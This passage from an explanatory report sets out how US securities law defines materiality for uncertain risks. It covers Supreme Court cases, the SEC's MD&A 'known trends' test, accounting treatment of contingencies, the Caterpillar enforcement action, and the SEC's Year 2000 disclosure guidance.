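# Materiality standards for uncertain risks: climate, cybersecurity and AI safety disclosure

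## What "material" means in US securities law

US courts and regulators use materiality to decide whether a fact matters enough to investors for a company to be liable for hiding or misstating it. Under the standard the Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable investor would treat it as important when investing or voting. In March 2024 John White, who once ran the division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that reviews company filings, told an SEC advisory committee that the Court's definitions were still the law, as Thomson Reuters reported in *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*. White stressed the word "would", because it is not enough that a fact could interest somebody.

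The standard is easy to apply to a factory that burned down last month, but much harder to apply to something that may never happen or whose cost nobody can work out in advance. Since the late 1990s, the SEC and the companies it oversees have faced this problem with the Year 2000 computer bug, climate change, cyberattacks and, most recently, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

### Who must file, and what

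A company comes under the SEC's reporting rules if it lists securities on a US exchange, has enough shareholders, or completes a registered public offering. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to lighten the rules for most of these companies, reports that 5,976 companies filed on the agency's domestic forms in 2024, down from 6,996 in 2004. The shareholder test covers companies with more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders, or at least 500 who are not "accredited investors" (broadly, investors with enough money or expertise to need less protection). According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company may exclude from that count people who received their shares through an employee compensation plan in an exempt offering. A company can therefore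 grow very large on money from a limited number of funds and wealthy people without coming under the reporting rules.

The first document is usually a registration statement, which describes a company's business, finances and risks. The company files it before selling securities to the public. It then files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify parts of these reports. The largest companies have 60 days after the end of the year to file the 10-K, and the smallest have 90. Companies use Form 8-K to report events too important to leave until the next periodic report, such as a major contract, an acquisition or the departure of a director, and they often have four business days to file it. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace the three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, Form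 10-S (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026).

A set of rules called Regulation S-K determines most of the non-financial content of these filings. It has more than 100 "line items", each requiring a particular piece of information. One is Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain the company's results and prospects, including known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely", in the SEC's wording, to have a material effect. Another requires risk factors, which describe what makes the investment risky. Both appear in the 10-K, and companies update them in later reports.

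The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) points out that the large majority of line items have no materiality qualifier, so a company must disclose the information whether or not its investors care. The Committee is a research group that wants the SEC to add such a qualifier to every line item, and its account of the costs should be read with that in mind. Risk factors work differently, because the company picks the risks it considers material. The average company listed nearly 32 risk factors in 2023. The Committee attributes this largely to fear of lawsuits, and the average kept rising even after the SEC urged companies in 2020 to drop boilerplate.

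### When a company has to speak

US law does not require companies to disclose every material fact. A company has to disclose a fact only if a rule or form calls for it, or if something the company has already said would mislead investors without it. The Supreme Court has observed that companies can limit what they have to disclose under the antifraud provisions "by controlling what they say to the market", as quoted in Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*.

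The most important antifraud provision is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts that listeners need to avoid being misled. It rests on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers both registered and unregistered securities, so a private company that files no 10-K can still violate the rule by misleading the people who buy its shares.

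In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far silence can count as fraud. A subsidiary of Macquarie stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was shrinking, and its share price fell 41%. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that the MD&A rules required Macquarie to discuss the cap and that its silence was therefore fraud.

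The Court unanimously disagreed. It distinguished half-truths, which are statements that leave out a critical qualification, from pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing on the matter. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A company can still violate an MD&A requirement by saying nothing, but investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the silence made a statement misleading.

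Who can act against a company therefore depends on what it did. The SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules, including against pure omissions, and the Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations as crimes. People who bought securities under a registration statement can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes the company liable for leaving out a material fact that the rules required. Investors who traded later on the open market mostly have to rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show a false or misleading statement and scienter, meaning an intention to deceive (many courts also accept recklessness). This gives a company an incentive to leave a hard-to-measure risk out of its annual report altogether, because an omission exposes it mainly to the SEC, while mentioning the risk but playing it down may also give its shareholders a case.

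### The reasonable investor and the "total mix"

The definition of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a takeover dispute. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from its founder and his family, and had put five of its people on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National for National securities. Shareholders approved the deal based on a joint proxy statement, the document companies send shareholders when asking for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over what the statement had left out, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

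The appeals court had sided with Northway, treating as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was far too low and warned that managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It replaced "might" with "would", and required "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would see the fact as important. Northway did not have to prove that the missing fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would probably have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's thinking. The Court also expressed the test as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

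Shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors. Given that total mix of information, the Court could not call it obvious that the president's extra title would have told them much more. A second omission concerned price. Part of the payment to TSC's shareholders was in National warrants (rights to buy National's shares later), which traded at $5.25 but which an investment bank had valued at about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower figure cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies answered that by November the share price had already risen on news of the deal, and that at early October prices the premium was still 14% with the warrants at $3.50. The Supreme Court held that reasonable people could differ on whether these facts were material, so a judge could not decide the question without a trial.

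A company adds little to the total mix of information by telling investors about widely reported dangers, such as the existence of hackers or a warming climate. It can add more by disclosing what it alone knows about its own exposure to them.

### Events that may not happen

The parties in *TSC* disputed the importance of omitted facts that already existed, whereas *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a merger that might not happen. Combustion Engineering and Basic began discussing a merger in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger negotiations. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares in the meantime sued.

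Basic argued for a bright-line rule that merger talks could not be material until the two sides had agreed in principle on price and structure, since most such talks may come to nothing and early news of them could raise false hopes. The Court answered that investors can understand that a merger might fall through. It accepted that a bright-line rule is easier to follow, but said that a rule making one fact decisive in every case will always cover too much or too little. It also rejected the appeals court's view that information became material simply because the company had denied it.

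In place of both the Court adopted a test from a 1968 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing the probability that it will occur against its anticipated magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". Written as a formula, with *p* for the probability, *M* for the size of the effect and *V* for the value of the company, the quantity to look at is

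*p* × *M* / *V*

In this simplified example, a company's shares trade at $30 and a possible buyer would pay $46, the price in *Basic*. The other figures in the example are invented. A merger would add $16 a share, and failed talks would leave the price unchanged.

| Event | Probability | Effect per share | Probability × effect | As a share of $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, after one exploratory call | 2% | $16.00 | $0.32 | 1.1% |
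| Merger, after the board hires bankers | 25% | $16.00 | $4.00 | 13.3% |
| Merger, with the price nearly settled | 80% | $16.00 | $12.80 | 42.7% |
| Sale of a small plant, almost signed | 90% | $0.50 | $0.45 | 1.5% |

Even after the bankers are hired, the merger has only a one-in-four chance of succeeding, but it still outweighs the near-certain sale of the plant by about nine to one. The Court cited an earlier decision with a similar result, *SEC v. Shapiro* (1974), which treated merger negotiations as material because the merger, though still less than probable, promised a very substantial rise in earnings per share.

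The multiplication is only an aid, though. The Court spoke of balancing, set no cut-off for the result, and quoted an advisory committee's view that nobody can translate materiality into a numerical formula. It instead listed evidence to look for, including board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations for the probability, and the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price for the magnitude.

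### Why percentages do not settle it

Accountants have long wanted a firmer test, and many have used the rule of thumb that an error is immaterial if it changes an item in the accounts by less than 5%. The SEC's staff addressed this practice in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). Such bulletins explain how the staff apply the rules, but the Commission does not formally approve them. The staff gave the example of a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents. They concluded that managers and auditors may not treat these errors as immaterial just because they fall below 5%. They accepted the percentage as a first step, but found no basis in law or in the accounting literature for stopping there.

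If an overstatement of two cents a share is 4% of earnings, the company truly earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. If analysts had expected 51, the error hides the company's failure to meet their forecast. The staff listed this among the circumstances that can make a small misstatement material, along with errors that turn a loss into a profit, keep the company within the terms of its loans, raise managers' bonuses or conceal something illegal. The bulletin covers only misstatements in financial statements, and in a footnote the staff left aside whether events can be material to investors for non-financial reasons.

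Managers also judge some errors above the 5% threshold to be immaterial. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied correspondence in which SEC staff had questioned companies about errors in their accounts. In most of the cases, managers called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin, and they tended to acknowledge this openly. These cases are not a random sample of accounting errors, but neither the SEC's staff nor the managers treat 5% as decisive, which makes it hard to regard as a working threshold.

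In 2011 the Supreme Court decided *Matrixx v. Siracusano*, a case about what a company had told investors about its cold remedy, Zicam. The nasal versions of Zicam brought in 70% of Matrixx's product revenues, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. Matrixx had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. Researchers had also presented findings at a conference, and nine plaintiffs had brought four lawsuits, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011). Matrixx gave investors only favourable information about the product. It warned that people might sue, but shareholders complained that it didn't mention that some already had.

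Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant link, meaning a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court unanimously let it proceed. The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) quotes the central passage, which says that the mere existence of reports of harm is not enough, but that the "something more" can come from their "source, content, and context" and need not be statistical significance. At that early stage, the Court was deciding whether the shareholders had alleged enough, and nobody had yet proved that Zicam harmed anyone. This is part of why the decision matters for uncertain risks, since investors may reasonably care about a danger well before scientists can confirm it.

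### The accounting scale for possible losses

Financial statements use a separate scale for uncertain losses. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, set it out in 1975 in its Statement No. 5, and it remains in use. The scale applies to loss contingencies, which are existing situations that may turn out to have cost the company money, such as a pending lawsuit. Managers classify a loss as "probable" if the future event that would confirm it is likely to occur, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if the chance is in between. The standard attaches no percentages to these terms.

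If a loss is probable and managers can reasonably estimate it, the company deducts it from profit at once. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note and either estimates the loss or its range or says that it cannot. Companies generally don't mention remote losses.

This treats rare disasters differently from *Basic*, under which a very large magnitude can make up for a low probability. On the accounting scale, a low probability usually ends the inquiry before anyone looks at the magnitude. Suppose a company worth $1 billion faces one lawsuit with an 80% chance of costing $10 million and another with a 5% chance of costing $600 million. It books the first as a loss. If its managers regard 5% as remote, the second appears nowhere in the accounts, although its expected cost is $30 million, compared with $8 million for the first. The scale also covers only conditions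 that exist on the date of the accounts, so it applies to a claim over last year's accident but not to the chance of an accident next year.

Either approach requires at least a rough estimate of the event's likelihood or size. That is feasible in a merger, because the board has minutes, the bankers have instructions and the buyer has named a price. Without such evidence, the calculation doesn't help. If managers can say only that the probability of the $16 merger gain lies between 1% and 30%, the expected effect lies between 0.5% and 16% of the share price, and they could defend either disclosure or silence. The Court in *Basic* confined itself to mergers and declined in a footnote to address other speculative information, such as earnings forecasts. The accounting literature, if anything, allows more error where measurement is poor. In a passage that the SEC staff quoted in 1999, the accounting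 board noted that accountants may tolerate larger errors when less precision is attainable, so a misstatement that would be material in a company's unpaid bills might be trivial in its estimate of what a lawsuit will cost.

Under *Matrixx*, a company cannot excuse its silence by citing a lack of statistical proof. But Matrixx had complaints from users of a product that brought in most of its revenue, which gave a court evidence about both the likelihood and the size of the risk. A company facing a kind of accident that has never happened has no such reports to weigh.

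## The "known trends" test in management's discussion, 1980 to 2024

The probability/magnitude test in *Basic* is hard to use when nobody can estimate the probability. The SEC's rules for MD&A handle that problem differently. Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which sets out what MD&A must contain, requires managers to discuss the trends and uncertainties they know about. Since 1989, the SEC's guidance has leaned towards disclosure when managers can't judge whether something will happen.

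### Why the SEC asked managers to look ahead

The SEC had long barred predictions from company filings. It feared that inexperienced investors would put too much trust in a forecast in an official document, as Romajas recounts in *The Duty to Disclose Forward-Looking Information* (1993). The agency dropped the ban in 1973. In 1979 it adopted a safe harbor, under which a forecast in a filing doesn't count as fraudulent unless it lacked a reasonable basis or the company made it in bad faith. Companies could still choose whether to publish forecasts.

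Management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) began in 1968 as a few summary remarks on unusual conditions that made the accounts a poor guide to the business. In 1980 the SEC expanded it into a full discussion of a company's cash, capital and results, including known trends. Accounts mostly record the past, so a company can report its best profits ever in the year before its main contract runs out, and an investor who reads only the numbers won't foresee the problem. The SEC wanted investors to look at the company "through the eyes of management" and judge whether past results were likely to continue.

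Some accountants thought this did not go far enough. In 1986 the firm Coopers & Lybrand proposed that companies disclose more about their business risks and that auditors review those disclosures. Seven large firms then published a similar proposal. According to the SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (1989), virtually all of the 196 commenters opposed these ideas, and most saw no need to change the rules. Several suggested that the SEC instead enforce its existing rules or explain them better, so its staff began reviewing how well companies were complying.

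In early 1988 the staff began reviewing 218 companies in 12 industries, including airlines, drug makers and grocery chains. They sent comment letters to 206 of these companies, and 72, about a third of those reviewed, amended their filings. A second round covered 141 companies and led to 139 letters and, by May 1989, 53 amendments. The amendments are better evidence of inadequate disclosure than the letters, because some letters only asked for supporting information or for better disclosure in future filings. More than half of the amendments across both rounds substantially expanded the MD&A.

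The SEC concluded that the wording of Item 303 was sound and that companies needed help applying it. In May 1989, it published an interpretive release containing the test that companies and their lawyers have argued about since.

### The two-step test

The test applies only to things that management already knows. The SEC gave falling product prices, a shrinking market share and the likely loss of an important contract as examples of what companies must discuss. A company may also predict a trend that has not yet begun, but it doesn't have to. The test also covers what the SEC calls known uncertainties. Suppose a company's government contract expires next year and a competitor has found a way to do the work more cheaply. The company doesn't know whether it will keep the contract, but it knows why renewal is doubtful and roughly how much revenue it would lose.

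Managers then ask whether the known trend or event is likely to "come to fruition", in the release's phrase. If they determine that it is not reasonably likely to occur, they do not have to disclose it.

If managers cannot make that determination, they must assume it will happen and objectively assess its effect on the company. They must then disclose it unless they determine that a material effect on the company's finances is not reasonably likely. Each determination must be objectively reasonable when they make it, so a manager's sincere optimism is not enough.

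The SEC illustrated the test with Superfund, a 1980 law that makes companies pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. In the example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has correctly named a company as a potentially responsible party at three waste sites, and the company has no defence under the statute. Its investigations are still preliminary, so it doesn't know how much the clean-up will cost. The EPA has named other companies too, but it is unclear whether they will contribute, or how much insurance will cover.

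The managers know about the sites and cannot say that a bill is not reasonably likely, so they must assume that one will come. They must judge its effect starting from the whole cost of the clean-up, because liability under Superfund is "joint and several", which means any one of the responsible companies may have to pay for everything. They can take insurance and other companies' contributions into account, but only after considering whether the insurer might dispute the claim and whether the other companies can be relied on to pay. If they still can't rule out a material effect, they must disclose the problem and quantify it as far as is reasonably practicable.

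Suppose the company earns $50 million a year and its engineers can say only that its bill will fall between $2 million and $200 million. Under *Basic*, its managers would need some idea of how likely the higher figures are, whereas the 1989 test requires disclosure if they have no grounds for dismissing those figures. A manager who doesn't know how likely or how large a loss is therefore has to disclose more than one who has good reason to think it is small.

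The MD&A test treats uncertain liabilities in nearly the opposite way from the accounts. In *A Practical Guide to Writing Environmental Disclosures*, Elliott, Morley and Pitt (1995) noted that accounting principles let a company leave out a figure for a liability it cannot estimate, but that it may still have to describe the liability in its MD&A. The three lawyers, one of them a former SEC general counsel, warned that companies were taking a risk by staying quiet. In a Price Waterhouse survey, about 62% of responding public companies admitted that they did not reflect known environmental problems in their financial reports. By then the EPA was giving the SEC lists of the companies it had named at Superfund sites, so SEC staff could compare them with what the companies had told investors.

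Under the 1989 test, managers who know of a hazard must continue through the test even if they don't know its likelihood, but they have nothing "known" to disclose if they have never looked for the hazard. Guidance from the SEC (2003) narrows this gap by telling companies to consider the financial and non-financial information available to them, including information they would not have to publish. This includes an unread report already in a company's files, but the guidance doesn't require the company to commission one.

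Two passages in the 1989 release are also in some tension. One makes disclosure optional when a company would have to anticipate "a less predictable impact" of a known event, while the other requires the Superfund company to disclose because it cannot predict the impact. The passages are consistent if a company must describe the problem and its possible scale but doesn't have to forecast the outcome. The SEC did not say so, and a company that wants to disclose little can cite the first passage.

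### Caterpillar's Brazilian profits

In March 1992 the SEC brought its first case based entirely on a company's MD&A, against the machinery maker Caterpillar. Romajas describes the order in detail. In 1989 Caterpillar's Brazilian subsidiary brought in about 5% of the group's revenue but 23% of its net profit. Much of that profit came from currency gains, export subsidies and interest income during Brazil's hyperinflation. Caterpillar combined the subsidiary's results with the rest of the group's, so investors could not see how much of the profit depended on Brazil.

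In February 1990 Brazil was about to get a new government, which people expected to make sweeping economic reforms. Caterpillar's managers told the board that month that Brazil was volatile, and that its effect on the lower profits they projected for 1990 was significant enough that they felt they had to explain it in some detail. At the same meeting the directors approved the annual report. In the report's MD&A, the company told investors only that sales in Brazil could suffer from policies to curb inflation after the election.

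The new government took office in March and started its reforms at once. At the April board meeting, managers concluded that profits in Brazil would be "substantially lower than in 1989". In the quarterly report that followed, the company mentioned the uncertain Brazilian economy but told investors that its outlook had not changed since the annual report.

The SEC applied the second step of its test and found that managers, given what they had told the board, could not have ruled out a reasonable likelihood of lower earnings from Brazil. Caterpillar should therefore have explained how much it depended on the subsidiary, described the risk of materially lower earnings, and estimated the effect as far as it reasonably could. Showing the subsidiary's results separately in the accounts would not have been enough without that discussion.

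Caterpillar settled by consenting to an order to stop violating the reporting rules and to set up procedures for complying with the MD&A requirements, according to a summary by Bayless, an SEC official, in *Current Accounting Issues and Related Developments Affecting the Division of Corporation Finance* (1992). The SEC imposed no fine and did not accuse the company of fraud.

The case shows what evidence the SEC looks for, which in this instance was mostly board papers. Elliott and colleagues concluded that companies deciding what to disclose should start with what they tell their directors and senior managers, though not all of it has to become public. However, *Caterpillar* was a fairly easy test of how the rule deals with deep uncertainty. Although managers called Brazil hard to predict, they had predicted what would happen to its profits, and the SEC could quote them. Because the case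 settled, no court decided whether the SEC's reading of Item 303 was right.

### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

The first step depends on where "reasonably likely" begins, but the 1989 release did not give a figure. Edward Fleischman, a former SEC commissioner, suggested in a 1991 speech that it might be around 40%. Another commentator whom Romajas quotes read the test as much stricter, requiring managers to treat the event as certain unless they can determine that its probability is close to zero.

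These two readings give different results for many risks. A company that reasonably estimates a 20% chance of losing a major customer need not disclose the risk under Fleischman's reading, but must go on to the second step under the other.

In January 2002, after five accounting firms asked for more guidance on MD&A, the SEC responded in its *Commission Statement About Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* that "reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not". A company therefore cannot leave out an event just because it probably won't happen. The SEC added that economic downturns, changes in market prices and defaults on guarantees can all be reasonably likely under some conditions.

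The SEC restated the two-step test in its 2003 guidance. Companies must disclose a known trend or uncertainty unless they can conclude that it is not reasonably likely to occur, or that a material effect is not reasonably likely. The guidance followed a review of the annual reports of the 500 largest US companies. SEC staff sent comments to more than 350 of the companies, and many of the comments were about MD&A. The SEC asked for more analysis of trends but also told companies to cut immaterial detail. These instructions conflict when a company is unsure whether a risk is material, although the test requires disclosure in cases of doubt.

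The SEC built its 2010 climate guidance partly on the same test.

### The 2020 amendments

By 2020 the two-step test was three decades old, but the text of Item 303 still used different thresholds. For cash, companies had to disclose trends that were "reasonably likely" to have a material effect. For revenue and income, they had to disclose what they "reasonably expect". They had to disclose a change in the relationship between costs and revenue only if they knew of events that "will" cause it. The SEC amended the item so that "reasonably likely" applies throughout. A company that knows its labour costs are reasonably likely to rise faster than its prices now has to discuss this.

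Many commenters on the proposal were more interested in the underlying test than in its wording. Some called the test unclear and poorly understood. One complained that the second step makes a company prove a negative, since managers can avoid disclosure only by establishing that a material effect is not reasonably likely. Another wanted the SEC to replace the test with the one from *Basic*, which companies already used elsewhere and which the commenter found simple and understandable. Failing that, the commenter wanted managers to disclose only after determining that an effect was likely, because the existing presumption in favor of disclosure could lead companies to disclose immaterial information.

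The SEC kept "reasonably likely" and again declined to attach a percentage to it. It said companies need not disclose known events that may be only remotely likely. If an event is not remote, or if managers cannot assess its likelihood, they should ask whether it would be reasonably likely to have a material effect if it happened. If so, they should disclose it when a reasonable investor would think that omitting it significantly alters the mix of available information. The SEC said it had never intended to make companies prove that an event will not happen.

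The agency presented this as a clarification, but the new wording appears to change the second step. Under the 1989 version, managers who could not tell how large the effect would be had to disclose, because they could not rule out a material one. Under the 2020 version, they must disclose if a material effect would be reasonably likely, which seems to require some positive reason to expect one. The Superfund company with a bill of anywhere from $2 million to $200 million clearly had to disclose under the old wording. It probably still does, because a material bill is well within its range. But a company that had no idea of the size of its possible loss would have a better argument than before for not disclosing it.

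When a company cannot determine how likely an event is, the test still favors disclosure. The SEC expressly kept that feature and used it to defend the test, arguing that companies need guidance for such events.

The amendments took effect in February 2021.

### The two tests on the same company

The SEC had already called the *Basic* test "inapposite" to MD&A in a footnote to the 1989 release, because Item 303 has its own standard. In 2020 it explained more fully that the test came from a merger case, where managers can often readily estimate the probability, timing and effects of the event, and that commenters had found the test hard to apply when managers cannot make those estimates. The SEC also agreed with commenters that the test could require companies to disclose matters that are potentially large but improbable.

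A hypothetical company illustrates this. It is worth $10 billion, earns $500 million a year and faces three unrelated risks. Its managers have good evidence that the first risk has a 3% chance of causing a $6 billion loss and that the second has a 40% chance of causing a $300 million loss. The third could also cause a $6 billion loss, but they can say only that its probability is between 1% and 60%.

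| Risk | Probability × loss | As a share of $10 billion | *Basic* test | Known trends test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of losing $6 billion | $180 million | 1.8% | The stronger of the first two cases for disclosure | No disclosure if 3% is remote |
| 40% chance of losing $300 million | $120 million | 1.2% | The weaker of the first two cases for disclosure | Disclosure if $300 million is material |
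| 1% to 60% chance of losing $6 billion | $60 million to $3.6 billion | 0.6% to 36% | No clear answer | Disclosure |

*Basic* sets no cut-off, so it doesn't determine whether an expected loss of $180 million or $120 million is material, but under it the first risk outranks the second by three to two. The known trends test reverses that order. If managers can reasonably call a 3% chance remote, they never consider the size of the $6 billion loss. A 40% chance is much harder to dismiss, so they go on to the second step, where they consider the full $300 million without discounting it for probability.

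Whether a $300 million loss is material depends partly on what managers compare it with. Elliott and colleagues report that, as a rule of thumb, SEC staff in the 1990s often presumed an amount was material if it exceeded 10% of the relevant figure and immaterial if it was under 5%. The loss is 3% of the company's value but 60% of its annual profit. MD&A is about results and cash, so profit is the more natural comparison, and by that measure the loss would be difficult to leave out.

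The first row shows the argument for *Basic*. The 3% risk would cost an investor more on average than the 40% risk, and the event would destroy more than half of the company if it happened. A test that excludes a risk on probability alone can't account for this. Under *Basic*, companies would also apply the same standard to their MD&A and their fraud liability.

The SEC's case is that the MD&A would fill up with improbable disasters if every company reported risks of this kind. A large company could face many of them, including earthquakes, wars and the sudden loss of a whole market. If each were large enough to pass the *Basic* test, investors would have trouble finding the falling sales or expiring contracts that managers are already dealing with. The SEC expected its own threshold to avoid "voluminous disclosures or unnecessarily speculative information". Companies can still describe such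 dangers in their risk factors, which have no "reasonably likely" threshold.

The known trends test demands more than *Basic* in the third row. Multiplying probability by magnitude under *Basic* gives a range so wide that managers could justify almost any decision. Under the known trends test, the range of probabilities extends far above anything managers could call remote, so they must assume that the loss will occur and disclose it. Romajas treated the known trends test as simply the one with the lower threshold, which is right for the second and third risks but not for the first.

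The possible loss is the same in the first and third rows, but the company that has studied the risk and arrived at 3% can stay silent, while the company that can't narrow the range has to disclose the risk. That is reasonable if the 3% is well founded, since the first company then knows that the danger is slight. But it also gives managers a reason to prefer a confident low estimate to admitting that they don't know. The only safeguard is that their conclusion must be objectively reasonable, and it may be hard to show that a low estimate for a kind of event that has never happened was unreasonable.

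The SEC's guidance gives no definite answer for probabilities between these cases. A 15% chance of losing $6 billion has an expected cost of $900 million, or 9% of the company's value. Under Fleischman's figure of 40%, the managers could leave it out. Under the 2020 guidance, they could leave it out only if 15% counted as remote, which few people would accept. The 2020 guidance is the better authority because it is more recent, and it suggests that the two tests disagree over fewer large risks than the SEC's criticism of *Basic* implies.

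### Who can act when a company leaves out a known trend

The SEC can enforce Item 303 without proving fraud, as it did with Caterpillar. It had raised MD&A failures before that case, usually along with other charges. In a 1983 case, Ronson had not told investors that its largest customer had shut down the operations that used Ronson's products and would probably buy 30% to 50% less even after it resumed ordering. In later cases, the SEC found that America West Airlines had not discussed doubts about whether it could comply with its loan terms, and that Sony had said too little about its film business's losses. In each case, as with Caterpillar's Brazilian profits, the missing information concerned ordinary business problems the company already had.

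Item 303 gives shareholders no right to sue, so for decades they tried to use Rule 10b-5. As of 1993, no court had held a company liable under that rule for leaving a known trend out of its MD&A. Romajas argued that courts should impose such liability, because SEC reviews kept finding poor compliance and investors were missing the information they most needed.

The Supreme Court closed off most of this route in *Macquarie* (2024) by holding that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if Item 303 required disclosure. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether Macquarie, a fuel storage company, had broken Item 303 by not discussing a coming limit on sulfur in ships' fuel. The limit had already been adopted and had a set date, so the argument under the two-step test would have been mainly about its effect on the company. The 1989 release contains a similar example, in which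 a company discusses a new law that may require it to spend about $30 million on safety equipment for its vehicles.

The shareholders argued, reasonably, that investors know companies must disclose known trends in their MD&A and may therefore take a company's silence to mean there are none. The Court rejected the argument because it would make every omission from MD&A misleading, which would do away with Rule 10b-5's requirement of a misleading statement. It also pointed out that Congress had written liability for pure omissions into section 11 of the Securities Act but not into the provision behind Rule 10b-5.

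Shareholders can still sue over half-truths, and Caterpillar's reports might well have supported such a suit. The company told investors that its outlook had not changed, shortly after managers had told the board that Brazilian profits would be substantially lower. If the company had not mentioned Brazil or its outlook, a shareholder suing today would have a much weaker case, even though investors would have learned even less. The Court left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, could ever cover a pure omission.

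Finding and policing pure omissions from annual and quarterly reports is therefore mainly the SEC's job. In its 1991 fiscal year, the agency's staff reviewed about 24% of the companies that filed reports, according to Bayless. Even a careful reviewer cannot tell from a filing what the company's managers know and have left out. According to the 1989 release, the staff therefore ask what managers knew at the time when a company's results change materially and its earlier reports had not discussed the possibility. This works well enough for a lost customer or a fall in profits, which shows up in the accounts within a year or two. A company that stays silent about the risk of a rare disaster will usually have no such change in its results, so the staff will have no reason to ask.

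## Guidance on the Year 2000 problem, climate and cyber risk, 1998 to 2021

Between 1998 and 2018, the SEC explained how its existing rules applied to the Year 2000 computer problem, climate change and cyberattacks, without waiting for these risks to affect a company's results. It did this mainly through interpretive releases, in which the SEC tells companies how it reads a rule without writing a new one. A company could still leave out a risk it judged immaterial, although the Year 2000 release came close to removing that choice.

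### The Year 2000 test

Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Managers knew the date of the problem but not how much damage it would do. President Clinton put the worldwide cost of repairs alone at tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

SEC staff first issued reminders, in a legal bulletin in October 1997 and a more specific version in January 1998. The share of annual reports containing the phrase "Year 2000" rose from 10% of those filed in early 1997 to 70% after the second bulletin. But a staff task force read the filings of 1,023 companies in 12 industries and found that many gave investors too little detail. The Commission responded with release 33-7558, published in the Federal Register (1998) that August.

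Under the release, a company had to discuss the problem in its MD&A if either of two conditions held:

- its assessment of its Year 2000 issues was not complete, or
- its managers determined that the consequences would have a material effect on its business, results or financial condition, "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences".

The first condition did not depend on materiality. A company that was still checking its systems had to tell investors so, even if it had found no problems. The SEC did not consider an assessment complete until the company had taken reasonable steps to verify the readiness of any supplier, customer or other outside party whose failure could materially harm it. Companies often did this by sending questionnaires.

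The two-step test lets managers avoid disclosing a hazard they have never looked for. The SEC closed this gap for the Year 2000 problem by stating in a footnote that no company could reasonably claim not to know about the issue, and by treating an unfinished inquiry as a reason for disclosure in itself.

For the second condition, managers had to judge the effects on what the SEC called a "gross" basis. They had to assume that their own systems would fail unless they had clear evidence of readiness, and that important suppliers and customers would not be ready unless those firms had said in writing that they expected to be. Insurance counted only if the policy specifically covered Year 2000 losses, was broad enough to cover all the risks, and would pay an amount the company could quantify.

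Suppose a company earns $50 million a year and is repairing its systems. Its managers think there is a 5% chance that the repairs will fail, which would shut its factories and cost $30 million. The expected loss is $1.5 million, or 3% of annual profit, which they might well call immaterial. On a gross basis, they had to assume the repairs would fail and start from the full $30 million, or 60% of profit. They could drop that assumption only once the company had substantially finished testing its systems and reviewing outside parties, and so had a reasonable basis for believing it was ready.

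The SEC expected the vast majority of companies to meet at least one of the conditions. In effect, it presumed that the risk was material and left companies to show otherwise.

### What companies had to tell investors

A company that met either condition had to disclose its readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. On readiness, it had to describe its progress on ordinary computer systems and on equipment with embedded chips, such as elevators and factory machinery, and give a timetable for the remaining stages. It also had to report its progress in checking important outside parties.

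Companies had to disclose the past and estimated future costs of fixing their Year 2000 problems if these were material. The cost of a new computer system counted only if the company had bought it earlier than it otherwise would have because of the Year 2000 problem.

The SEC asked each company for a reasonable description of its "most reasonably likely worst case" scenarios. A company that did not know its worst case had to disclose that, along with what it had done to find out and how it intended to handle the uncertainty. Companies also had to explain how they were preparing for these scenarios. A company with no contingency plan had to say so, and say whether and when it would make one.

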